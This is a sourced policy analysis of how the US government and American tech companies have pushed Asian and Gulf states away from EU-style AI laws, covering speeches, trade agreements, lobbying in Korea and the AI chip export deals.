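# US government and tech industry pressure on Asian and Gulf states against EU-style AI rules

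## What US officials have said about AI rules abroad

Since February 2025 the Trump administration has urged other governments not to regulate artificial intelligence the way the European Union does, and American technology companies have lobbied Asian governments to the same end. US officials often treat three aims as one. They want other countries to have fewer strict AI rules, buy American technology and keep Chinese technology out. These aims are separate, since a country could pass a demanding AI law and still fill its data centres with American chips.

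### The European law and the alternative

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, was the first comprehensive AI law. It bases a system's legal duties on how much harm the system could do. The European Commission's guide *AI Act* lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and the mass scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. "High-risk" uses, such as software that sorts job applications, marks exams or helps decide who gets a loan, are legal but must meet detailed requirements. A third group of systems has only disclosure duties, and the EU does not regulate the rest.

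Those tiers fit a large language model badly, since the same model can mark exams in one place and write recipes in another. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing last updated in October 2026, describes how legislators added a separate chapter on such general-purpose models before the bill passed. Makers of these models must document them and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of the most capable models must also test for serious risks and report incidents. Fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*. Anyone who places AI on the EU market has to comply, wherever they are based, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

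The EU has since slowed down. A set of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules. The timetable now looks like this:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on the first eight practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules; enforcement begins |
| 2 December 2026 | Ninth ban, on AI that makes non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material |
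| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for uses such as hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI built into regulated products |

The delay does not repeal the Act. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much, called the changes more cosmetic than real in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and complained that the EU had only given itself more time.

US officials recommend a light-touch alternative, in which a country relies on voluntary guidance and its existing laws instead of a general AI law with penalties. The EU classifies the loan software described earlier as high-risk because of what it does, and the developer has AI-specific duties before any borrower complains. Under a light-touch approach, the developer has no AI-specific duties, and the bank answers to its usual supervisor under existing lending and discrimination law.

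### From Paris to New Delhi

Vice President JD Vance gave the first full statement of the American position on 11 February 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, and that the future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Spectator, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*). He argued that heavy regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off, and would protect the companies already on top. He still supported some regulation, and *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, an admiring commentary from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, quotes him calling for "international regulatory regimes" that foster AI "rather than strangle it".

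In his speech, Vance attacked two EU laws by name, both older than the AI Act. He never mentioned the AI Act itself, as Duball notes in *Deregulation, competition take center stage at AI Action Summit*. He treated the Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms handle illegal and harmful content, as censorship. He also blamed the compliance costs of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, for driving smaller firms out of Europe. His strongest criticism was of governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, which he said the United States "cannot and will not accept". He was milder on AI policy itself, urging other countries to follow the American path "if it makes sense for your nation".

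The United States then declined to sign the summit's closing statement, a pledge to make AI open, inclusive, ethical and safe. Adamson and Madhani (2025) reported for the Associated Press, in *Vance rails against 'excessive' regulation at Paris AI summit*, that more than 60 countries signed, including China. Britain also declined. Its spokesman cited national security and a lack of practical clarity about global governance, and said the decision had nothing to do with the Americans. Whether or not that is true, a government's agreement with Washington is not enough to show that Washington pressured it.

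Five months later the administration put its position into a strategy document, the AI Action Plan of July 2025. CNAS's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) reprints much of it with comments by researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In the international chapter the administration undertook to export the whole American "AI technology stack", from chips to applications and standards, to every country willing to join "America's AI alliance". If the United States failed to meet that demand, the drafters warned, those countries would turn to its rivals. (Trump ordered the export programme itself the same month, in Executive Order 14320.)

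The plan's criticism of AI rules is directed at international bodies, including the United Nations, the OECD, the G7 and the G20. It says too many of their efforts have favoured "burdensome regulations" or vague codes of conduct, or have let Chinese companies shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Michael Depp of CNAS thought this was more a stronger expression of long-standing scepticism than a change of policy, and noted that the United States had itself proposed some vague codes of conduct.

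America's AI Action Plan calls for federal agencies to limit AI funding for US states whose AI rules might interfere with that funding. Abroad, it proposes deals with foreign buyers of American AI that meet US-approved security requirements. It also proposes penalties, including secondary tariffs, for allies that sell China goods restricted by US export controls. Those penalties are meant to help contain China, and the plan makes no comparable threat over foreign AI laws.

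In February 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The White House published the speech as *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026). Kratsios argued that AI governance has to be local. A parliament in Hanoi or Seoul that chose an EU-style law would be governing locally, but Kratsios also told his listeners what kind of rules to choose. He said that putting their own people first did not mean building "a regulatory regime" that trades away the capacity to innovate "for the self-satisfaction of technocrats", and he recommended updating existing rules sector by sector.

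Kratsios spent much of the speech promoting American technology. Many governments use "AI sovereignty" to mean building their own systems, but he redefined it as "owning and using best-in-class technology", by which he meant mostly American technology, with local companies taking part. "They build it; it's yours," he said of American data centres. He announced new financing, a scheme to include partner countries' leading AI firms in American export packages, and a corps of technical volunteers run by the Peace Corps.

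At the same summit, the United States, along with China and the EU, endorsed the non-binding Delhi Declaration. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) took the US endorsement as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while refusing binding international rules. That seems right, and it makes the US refusal to sign in Paris look less like a matter of fixed principle.

US officials continued to press their case through the spring. In April Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, told an audience in Brussels that European regulation was driving away American companies and leaving Europe with a technology lag that would take years to reverse. In May the United States and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) held their first ministerial meeting on AI, which gave the administration a forum with the whole region.

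### The case against early rules

The strongest version of the American case begins with the argument that a legislature writing detailed rules for a young technology is guessing, and that its guesses are slow to correct once they are law. The EU's experience supports this. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose models, which are now the systems that matter most. The European standards bodies, which were supposed to specify the high-risk requirements in technical terms, missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one standard by October 2026. The EU had to postpone the compliance date because companies did not have full instructions for complying.

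According to Mills, the Commission estimates that the rules add €23,850 to €40,400 to the cost of each of certain high-risk systems. That would matter far more to a ten-person company selling recruitment software than to Google, so the claim that regulation favours incumbents is plausible for small firms in the high-risk tier. It is much less convincing for the most advanced models, because there the EU puts its heaviest duties on the biggest developers, and they have not acted as if they expect to benefit. At the Paris summit, for example, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, dismissed the need for further restrictions in Europe.

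Kratsios described developing countries as falling behind just as AI takes off, and blamed a fixation on "speculative risks" for isolating them. But he named money and technical skill as the two additional barriers these countries face. He had mentioned regulatory uncertainty earlier in the speech, as one of two things slowing adoption in America. The other was a lack of public trust, and he called frameworks that safeguard the public "necessary" to earn it, so by his account some regulation helps adoption.

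The remaining argument concerns China. The R Street Institute argued that if rules hold back American companies, autocratic governments will fill the gap. In the CNAS commentary, Vivek Chilukuri cited the precedent of Huawei, which often beat Western competitors in 4G and 5G networks by bundling equipment with financing and continuing support. This is a good precedent for selling AI in packages but a weaker argument against AI laws, since Huawei's advantage lay in its offer, and an even-handed AI law would bind Chinese suppliers as well as American ones. A stronger argument would be that American firms obey such laws and Chinese firms evade them, but that depends on how well each country enforces its rules.

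### Whether "light touch" still fits

The Trump administration began by removing AI rules. Trump repealed Biden's main AI order on his first day back in office, and in December 2025 he signed an order meant to block US states from regulating AI. The administration's policy became harder to classify during 2026.

On 21 May Trump called off the signing of an order on advanced AI because he disliked the draft. According to Fortune (2026), he told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. He signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. Under the order, as described in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, officials develop a secret benchmark for the hacking abilities of AI models and set a threshold. A developer may ask whether its model crosses that threshold. If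 it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model. The access period was 90 days in the earlier draft, and Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that Politico considered the cut a victory for the industry.

Every step in Trump's order is voluntary, and the order expressly disclaims any power to create a licensing requirement. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) nevertheless says the order builds substantial machinery, and calls it the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release.

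Later that month the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, went further. He imposed export controls on the newest models from Anthropic, a leading American AI company, and its Fable and Mythos models came off the market. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) described this as in effect a licensing regime, and part of a pattern in which the White House steers companies one at a time without publishing rules. Dean Ball, who had advised the same administration on AI, said a government willing to "arbitrarily and abruptly remove America's best models from all foreign use" no longer took its own export strategy seriously. A Southeast Asian ministry deciding whether to depend on American AI probably learned more from this episode than from any speech.

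Officials also softened slightly on working with other countries. At the start of June, Helberg repeated that the administration was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies", but saw possible benefits in coordinating on "real-world harms" such as cyberattacks, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes. He said the administration had not decided how to proceed, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'*.

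By autumn Trump was asking the industry to police itself. On 29 September he and the heads of the leading AI companies signed a voluntary pact of 308 words, which he called "almost a constitution". The companies promised safety protocols and internal monitoring teams. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), they also promised independent audits, and Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Trump had earlier posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. David Robinson, who had recently resigned from OpenAI's safety team, told the Associated Press that the pact was "no substitute for hard law", in a story ABC News carried as *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering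 whether to give the pact legal force.

In a social media post about the June order, the White House denied that it was conducting oversight of AI models (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026, *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*). Trump opened the order by crediting American leadership to a refusal to burden the industry with regulation. On this view, the administration is not being inconsistent, because cyber defence and export controls are national security measures rather than AI regulation, and the country still has no general AI law with fines.

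"Light touch" therefore still describes American statute law, but it no longer describes how the American government treats its AI companies. Trump can summon the heads of the leading labs to lunch, and his officials can withhold their products from the world. Few of the Asian and Gulf governments invited to copy the American approach have similar power over the companies whose models their citizens use. If they pass no law, they must rely on guidance, whatever older laws happen to cover, and decisions made in Washington.

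### Aims, conditions and effects

The speeches are good evidence of US aims, which have been consistent since Paris, but poor evidence of any conditions attached to them. In none of the speeches described here did an official name a consequence for a country that passed an AI law. Vance came closest with "cannot and will not accept". He had elsewhere floated rethinking American commitments to NATO if Europe cracked down on Elon Musk's platform X, so he was clearly willing to tie security to technology rules, but that remark concerned a social network in Europe. Published transcripts will not show what American officials tell Asian or Gulf ministers in private.

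The effects of these speeches are even harder to establish. Europe was their most direct target, and it did postpone its rules for high-risk AI. American pressure may have contributed, but President Macron was already promising "We will simplify" at the Paris summit where Vance spoke, and the EU gave the missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. The speeches alone are not enough to determine how much the pressure mattered. They are even weaker evidence of any effect on Asian and Gulf governments, because officials aimed fewer of them at those governments.

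## Trade agreements, trade complaints and industry lobbying in Asia

Trade documents are better evidence than speeches in one respect, because they record what a government has promised and what Washington may do if it breaks the promise. They also record American companies' requests, most of which concern cloud services, online platforms and government contracts. Only a few concern AI law.

### From company complaint to trade case

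In September 2025 the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) invited companies to name foreign barriers to their exports. Responses were due by 30 October for the 2026 edition of its National Trade Estimate report, a yearly list of such barriers (USTR, 2025). The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which lobbies for technology and telecoms companies, reported 516 barriers in 61 countries. CCIA (2025) described these filings as one of the main bases for USTR's choices and said they set the agency's enforcement agenda for the coming year.

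A lobby group has reason to make its own filings sound important. When USTR (2026) released the report on 31 March, it credited US embassies and other government agencies as well as public comments. Still, some complaints clearly come from companies. One new item concerns a South Korean tender for AI computing power. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Three More Pages on Korea's Digital Barriers* (2026), USTR cited American cloud providers who said they had been excluded.

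Being on the list carries no penalty, but USTR can use it in negotiations. El Salvador used to require lenders to keep credit histories on site, but allowed cloud storage after trade talks with the US. The Canadian law professor Michael Geist thinks Washington wants to repeat this elsewhere (Geist (2026), in *The Global Battle for Data Control*).

USTR can also open a case under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets it investigate a foreign practice and penalise it, for instance with tariffs. An ordinary domestic policy can become a case. In September 2026, for example, USTR was investigating what Germany pays for new medicines. In a separate yearly review of intellectual property, called Special 301, USTR (2026) named Vietnam, out of more than 100 trading partners, as its only "Priority Foreign Country". That gave USTR 30 days to decide whether to open a Section 301 case against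 Vietnam. The grounds were intellectual property and had nothing to do with Vietnam's AI law.

Parts of the National Trade Estimate began as the companies' own complaints, but the report is also cited as evidence for those complaints. When six US trade associations wrote to the commerce secretary about Korea in August 2025, they cited the previous edition as evidence of Korea's barriers. ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours a tougher line on Korea, cites the new edition in the same way (ITIF 2026). Officials in Seoul could easily mistake the report for an independent finding.

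### AI in the 2026 report

*Trump's Updated "Special Book"* (St. Louis, 2026), by the trade director of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group and persistent critic of the USTR report, found that the new edition again lists the EU AI Act as a barrier. The edition also lists AI policies in five other jurisdictions, which St. Louis thinks is largely meant to oppose local AI industries. St. Louis names three of the five (Japan, Korea and Ecuador), and in each the complaint is that public money or contracts favour domestic firms.

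Japan and Korea both provide evidence of this. Japan is paying domestic companies up to ¥72.5 billion to build computing capacity for AI. OECD's *METI Subsidies for AI Computational Resources under the Economic Security Promotion Act* (2026) lists reducing reliance on foreign cloud providers as one of the aims. USTR objects that the scheme largely excludes foreign companies. In Korea, the science ministry accepted bids for AI chips and cloud services only from Korean companies. In The Asia Business Daily's *What the US Overlooks While Criticizing Korea’s Digital Barriers* (2026), a ministry official defended the decision as a response to special circumstances.

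According to the same newspaper, USTR's other new complaints about Korea concern cloud security, encryption and location data. They do not include Korea's AI Basic Act, a general AI law. CCIA's own summary of the report's digital complaints does not mention AI law either, although CCIA had good reason to publicize any complaint about it.

The evidence on India and Vietnam is less complete. Geist lists complaints about India's rule that payment data must stay on Indian servers and about Vietnam's extension of telecoms regulation to data centres and cloud services. *India's Digital Regulation in Focus*, by the law firm Sidley, covers the report's treatment of Indian rules on platforms, data and content. None of these is a complaint about AI law, but Geist catalogued only cloud and data rules, and either country could be among the two that St. Louis does not name.

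So the AI complaints in Asia are mostly aimed at selling American technology. USTR does not oppose "sovereign" systems in general. Twelve days before USTR published its complaint about Japan, the White House "welcomed" a Japanese plan for a sovereign cloud to hold government data. *Japan's Sovereign Cloud Commitment at the U.S.-Japan Summit* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the plan as an opportunity for American cloud providers. Washington seems to object mainly when American companies cannot compete for the work.

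### The Malaysian and Indonesian agreements

Since 2025 the administration has signed a series of Agreements on Reciprocal Trade, in which a partner accepts commitments on matters such as digital rules and the United States lowers a tariff. CCIA's *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026) counts ten by August 2026. Six of the partners are in Asia (Malaysia, Indonesia, Cambodia, Bangladesh, Taiwan and Jordan) and none is a Gulf state. Japan, India, Thailand, Korea and Vietnam had only frameworks for a deal when Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Impact of reciprocal trade agreements examined in annual trade barrier report* (2026) listed them. Korea and Vietnam are among the governments of most interest here because they have passed general AI laws, and neither has signed a binding agreement of this type.

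The Malaysian and Indonesian texts share two clauses that matter for AI, with different exceptions:

| Clause | Malaysia | Indonesia |
|---|---|---|
| No discrimination against US digital services | Yes, with a footnote that Malaysia "has the right to regulate in the public interest" | Yes, without the footnote |
| No demand for source code as a condition of doing business | Yes | Yes |
| A regulator may still demand code for a specific investigation or examination | Yes | Yes |
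| Other exceptions to the source code clause | Government procurement, critical infrastructure, financial safety, commercial contracts, changes to code needed to comply with the law | Government procurement |

A third clause, Article 3.3 of the *Indonesia - United States Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026), covers Indonesia's agreements with other countries. It requires Indonesia to "communicate with" the United States before signing a digital trade agreement that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests", but does not give the United States a veto. Article 5.3 goes further for preferential economic agreements by allowing the United States to end its own deal with Indonesia and restore the old tariff if talks fail. A pact with the EU that included AI safety checks might raise questions under both articles, since the agreement does not define "essential" interests.

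The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls provisions like these "anti–digital regulation clauses" in *The New Containment Doctrine*. The name fits some commitments well. Cambodia promised not to introduce a digital competition regime that "unreasonably or unjustifiably restricts U.S. commerce", and Malaysia agreed to stop requiring US platforms and cloud providers to pay 6% of their local revenue into a domestic fund. American negotiators evidently name a particular kind of rule when they want to stop it. CCIA sorts the clauses in all ten agreements under more than a dozen headings, none of which is AI law.

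### A test case: checks on high-risk AI in Indonesia

Would Indonesia breach the agreement if it passed a law, modelled on the EU AI Act, that required software that ranks job applicants to pass a check before sale? The law would apply to every supplier, Indonesian or foreign.

In *Deals Made Under Repealed Tariffs Should Be Reconsidered* (2026), Public Citizen argues that technology companies will call a law discriminatory even if it treats everyone alike, and it names AI regulation among the laws at risk. It also reads the source code clause as stopping Indonesian authorities from reviewing algorithms before they let a product onto the market.

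The wording gives the first argument less support than Public Citizen suggests. In Article 3.1, Indonesia gives up digital services taxes that discriminate "in law or in fact". Article 3.2, the general clause on digital services, omits those words. An Indonesian lawyer would say the omission was deliberate, so Article 3.2 doesn't cover neutral rules with unequal effects. On that reading, a neutral check on hiring software is safe. A rule for the largest AI models would be riskier, because it could fall mainly on American companies. In its January filing for the Special 301 review, CCIA (2026) already complained of "discriminatory computational thresholds in South Korea", meaning rules that apply above a certain amount of computing power.

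Article 3.4, which covers source code, would probably allow inspectors to ask for test results. Detailed technical documents are less certain, since the article also protects "other proprietary knowledge". It appears to forbid a rule that every developer hand over its code before sale. However, a regulator may demand code, or the algorithm in it, for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", an exception Public Citizen does not discuss. The exception would clearly cover an inquiry into complaints that the software rejects women, but it is debatable whether it covers a routine check before sale.

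The clearest conflict concerns physical products, which Public Citizen covers under health and safety rather than AI. Article 2.2 lets American goods that meet US or international standards into Indonesia "without additional conformity assessment requirements", which include checks before sale. For medical devices, an annex requires Indonesia to accept clearance by the US Food and Drug Administration as sufficient evidence that an American-made device meets Indonesia's requirements for sale. An American scanner with diagnostic AI could therefore go on sale with that clearance, whatever Indonesia's new law required of medical AI. The hiring software, which is sold online, may not count as a "good".

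Under a careful reading, the agreement would thus probably allow the hiring law but not the same checks on AI in medical devices. But its enforcement article provides no court or panel to settle such questions. If the United States thinks Indonesia has broken a promise, it may "take action in accordance with its domestic law", after consultations "when practicable". Indonesia could therefore face a tariff even if it had the better legal argument. Malaysia's footnote might not help much either. Public Citizen points out that governments lost 47 of 49 cases in which they relied on a similar exception at the World Trade Organization.

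There is a reasonable case for the clauses. Source code is often a software company's most valuable secret, and a government that demands it can pass it to a local rival. Repeated testing costs money and may not improve safety. Technical rules can also exclude foreign companies without naming them. In Korea, for example, no foreign cloud provider has obtained a security certificate at the middle level or above, according to Geist's summary of the USTR report. ITIF adds that Korean measures of this kind help Chinese competitors. These are good arguments against protectionism, but much weaker grounds for acting against an even-handed AI law.

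In return, the United States cut its threatened tariff on Indonesia from 32% to 19% and promised a zero rate for certain products (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Indonesia's government said it had persuaded the Americans to drop articles on nuclear reactors, the South China Sea and defence, leaving a deal "purely related to trade" (Indonesia's Cabinet Secretariat, *Indonesia, US Reach Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*). But Article 5.2 still commits Indonesia to align with US export controls, so the deal covers more than trade. The law firm DFDL notes that the deal places far more obligations on Indonesia than on the United States (*US Indonesia Trade Deal*).

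### After the Supreme Court ruling

The United States and Indonesia signed their trade deal on 19 February 2026. Almost immediately, the US Supreme Court struck down the "reciprocal" tariffs the deal was based on, because the emergency powers law Trump had used did not authorise them. By April, US customs was preparing a refund system, according to *US Multilateral Trade and Policy Developments* (2026), a bulletin from JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency.

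The ruling left the lower tariff worth little, because the higher rate it replaced no longer has a legal basis. The penalty stated in Article 5.3 is a return to that higher rate, so it has lost its legal basis too. Indonesia's commitments remained in the text, which is why Public Citizen called the benefits "illusory" and the costs real. The agreement takes effect only 90 days after both sides finish their legal procedures, so a government that has doubts can delay it.

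Public Citizen slightly overstates its case, because Washington has other tariffs. Trump imposed a blanket 10% tariff on imports under Section 122, which can last at most 150 days, and promised longer-lasting tariffs by other means. The ruling did not affect Section 301. The administration treats its trade deals as separate from the cancelled tariffs, and at least one partner still saw a reason to sign, since Jordan was missing from USTR's list of agreements in March but appeared on CCIA's in August.

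### Lobbying in Seoul

American companies have asked for changes to an Asian AI law most openly in Korea. On 18 August 2025, a week before President Lee Jae Myung met Trump, CCIA, the US Chamber of Commerce and four other associations wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick. Their letter, *Korea Digital Trade Multi association Letter to Sec. Lutnick* (2025), criticises Korea's "EU-inspired AI Act" on the grounds that it would burden American models and services. They wanted Korea to commit "to delay the implementation or enforcement of the AI Act". They also wanted more consultation with US companies, so that the detailed rules would be "risk-based" and let those companies export "the full AI tech stack".

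The associations did not ask South Korea to repeal its AI Act, and the EU also describes its own law as "risk-based". South Korea's AI Act came last among their complaints. Bills to regulate online platforms came first, and the associations estimated that these would affect $109 billion of American companies' revenue. In October, CCIA commented separately in writing on the draft decree for enforcing the AI Act, and also issued its comments in Korean.

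In November 2025 the US and Korean governments published a joint fact sheet promising that American companies would not face discrimination or "unnecessary barriers" in Korea's digital rules, including those for online platforms. Vepa, writing for the US Chamber, also lists commitments on personal data and on fair procedure in competition investigations. The commitments did not include the delay to the AI Act. As next steps, CCIA (2025) asked Seoul to abandon two platform bills, allow the export of detailed map data and reform its competition procedures.

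CCIA describes the fact sheet's digital promise as political and non-binding, but American politicians have found it useful. In April 2026 US lawmakers wrote to Seoul about unfair treatment of American businesses, including the online retailer Coupang. The Korean foreign ministry replied by repeating the assurance and citing the fact sheet, according to *South Korea tells US lawmakers it will ensure no discrimination* (Kim, 2026, Reuters). A company could try to use the promise against the AI Act, since the phrase "unnecessary barriers" is loose enough to allow that argument.

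By late 2026 the requests to Korea looked like this:

| Subject | American complaint or request | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| AI law | Delay the AI Act and consult US companies | Not in the November 2025 commitments |
| Online platforms | Drop bills aimed at the largest firms | Non-binding promise not to discriminate |
| Cloud services | End certification and network separation rules that keep US providers out | Still in the 2026 USTR report |
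| AI procurement | Stop excluding US firms from tenders | New in the 2026 USTR report |
| Map and location data | Permit exports | No permits granted by the end of 2025 |

On 2 November 2026 CCIA wrote to USTR again, in its *Letter to USTR on Pending Korean Legislation*, about bills it regards as aimed at US firms. The American Chamber of Commerce in Korea (AMCHAM) has taken a friendlier approach. In July it set up an AI Leadership Council of company executives, and on 25 November it hosted Ha Jung-woo, a senior presidential adviser on AI, along with Apple, Amazon Web Services, Qualcomm and others. AMCHAM's chairman praised Korea's ambition to become one of the world's top three AI powers and promised to work for a "predictable, business-friendly policy environment". Lee (2026), in *AMCHAM, AI policy chief discuss ways to deepen US-Korea cooperation*, reports no demand to change the AI law,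 and the participants described AI safety as building trust.

### Where companies disagree

Lobbyists are giving AI law higher priority. For the 2026 Special 301 review, CCIA (2026) added a section on "restrictive AI regulations and licensing mandates" in places such as Brazil, India and the EU. Its complaint about India includes "hybrid" copyright levies, which concern payment to authors and publishers more than safety.

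Other parts of the industry ask for something milder. BSA, which represents business software companies, wanted a US–Japan technology agreement to encourage "interoperable risk-based technology governance approaches" (BSA's *US-Japan* (2026)). A company that sells the same product in twenty countries can accept AI rules if they are compatible, and may prefer them to twenty sets of guidance. UL Solutions, which took part in AMCHAM's discussions in Seoul, tests and certifies products, so mandatory checks could bring it business.

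Several leading AI developers now ask for binding rules in the United States, which makes it harder for a trade association to tell an Asian government that American industry as a whole considers binding AI law a mistake. These developers need not support an EU-style law in Korea or Vietnam, since rules for the most powerful models are much narrower than a law that also covers hiring and credit.

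## AI chips and export packages for the Gulf and Southeast Asia

A refused export licence can leave a country without the chips it needs to train and run advanced AI, while a tariff makes its exports more expensive. Nvidia and a few other American companies design the best of these chips. Taiwanese factories make most of them, but Washington can control where they go because a US rule covers chips made abroad with American technology. That rule applies worldwide, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Buyers in many countries need a licence, and US officials can refuse one, attach conditions to it or change which countries need one.

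The published record shows US officials using chips mainly to keep American computing power away from Chinese companies and to sell American technology. It does not show them using chips to force a government to drop an AI law, though chips would be the obvious way to do it.

### Executive Order 14320

Trump signed Executive Order 14320, the basis of the export programme, on 23 July 2025. The order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, was meant to ensure that "American AI technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide" (Federal Register, 2025). "Governance models" might well include a light-touch approach to AI law, but the order does not define the phrase or use it again.

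More concretely, the order directs the secretary of state to support partner countries in creating "pro-innovation regulatory, data, and infrastructure environments" that suit American AI systems, and to analyse foreign rules that may make American products less competitive. An American diplomat could cite both instructions when asking a ministry to soften an AI bill, but the order sets no penalty for refusing. Its practical tools are all for exporters, and include loans, guarantees, equity investment and political risk insurance.

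### How the export programme works

The Commerce Department accepted proposals for the American AI Exports Program from 1 April to 30 June 2026. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) required companies to form a consortium, led by an American firm, that could supply a full-stack export package. The package had to include hardware and cloud services, data preparation, models, security, and applications for fields such as health care or farming. Applicants did not need a buyer.

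The department presumes that a package is American enough if US content makes up at least 51% of the value of its hardware. Americans must normally also own at least 51% of any company whose model is in the package. Companies from a "country of concern", such as China, may not join a consortium or work for it as subcontractors or local partners.

Countries that want their own AI industry get one concession. In exceptional cases, a foreign company can provide the models or most of the hardware as a "National Champion Enterprise", but only in packages for its home country. A Korean chipmaker, for example, could provide most of the hardware in a package for Korea but not for Indonesia.

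The department received 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On 16 November it named the first 33 packages. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, describes one of them, in which the software company Salesforce offers AI agents that run on its own and other companies' models, on American cloud infrastructure. (The "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the term Trump has ordered agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence".)

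US diplomats will now offer the packages to foreign buyers from a "menu". The consortia get faster reviews of their export licences and priority referrals for public finance. Some of that finance could come from ExportAI, an initiative that the US Export-Import Bank launched in May 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The government does not guarantee a licence, a loan or a sale. Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply for help with a single deal without offering the full stack.

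Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warned that the programme could become a way to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. That would leave Washington with little leverage, since a buyer could get much the same products without a package and would have little reason to change its laws for one.

The selection rules do not mention the buyer's AI law. Officials consider whether a proposal meets the programme's requirements, serves the executive order's goals, protects national security and has sound cybersecurity. Those goals include spreading American "governance models", so an official could perhaps use them to favour countries with light-touch rules. The call for proposals names standards only for cybersecurity and privacy, and it also accepts "comparable frameworks appropriate to the target markets".

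### The Gulf deals

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last days, in January 2025. The rule would have sorted countries into tiers under a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. Chip companies and allied governments protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

That same month Trump toured the Gulf and announced investment deals. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) would host a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. It also promised to invest in American data centres at least as large and powerful as those it built at home. Saudi Arabia pledged to invest $600 billion in the United States, and Nvidia agreed to supply chips to Humain, the kingdom's new state-owned AI company. The chips still needed export licences, and the US government took another six months to approve the first large ones for Humain and for G42,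 Abu Dhabi's leading AI company.

| Date | Buyer | What Washington allowed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | G42 and Humain | Up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each |
| July 2026 | The UAE government, G42, its affiliate Core42 and approved US companies in the UAE | Advanced chips without a licence |
| November 2026 | Qatar | Up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028 |

The numbers in the table are upper limits, and permitted chips may arrive late or never. Much of the computing power will also serve American companies. Of Qatar's 300,000 chips, 200,000 are for data centres run by US firms and 100,000 are for QAI, the national AI company, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). In October 2026 Humain announced plans for another 84 megawatts of Nvidia computing capacity, including 50 megawatts for an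 unnamed American customer (The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026)).

The Gulf states also depend heavily on one supplier, Nvidia. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*, calls this a huge bet and warns that the company's recent turmoil could complicate their plans.

The published terms of these deals fall into two groups, and neither includes AI law:

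| Purpose | Published terms |
|---|---|
| Stopping diversion to China and other rivals | For Qatar, controls on physical and remote access, checks on who the customers are, and continuing US monitoring; for G42 and Humain, security and reporting requirements |
| Investment in the United States | The UAE's promise to match its own data centres with American ones; Saudi Arabia's $600 billion pledge; a US–Qatar economic partnership "worth at least $1.2 trillion", which includes investment in the US |
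| Domestic AI law | None |

The security terms are the firmest part of the deals. The Commerce Department says Qatar's security terms resemble those in the department's earlier Gulf deals, and its Bureau of Industry and Security will monitor compliance. The investment figures are much less firm. Qatar's $1.2 trillion figure is more than five times the country's annual economic output, and the department mentions it as background to the chip deal but does not make any licence conditional on it.

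Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reports that the Commerce Department justified the US decision on the UAE by citing decades of cooperation against Iran, the UAE's "key role" during the American and Israeli strikes that began in February 2026, trade, and Emirati investment of more than $1 trillion in the United States. A country seeking the same treatment could infer from this list that it should be a useful military ally and a large investor, but not how it should regulate AI.

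Press releases only summarize the deals, which may also include private terms. Gulf governments have relied mostly on strategies and guidance for AI, so Washington had little EU-style law to negotiate away there.

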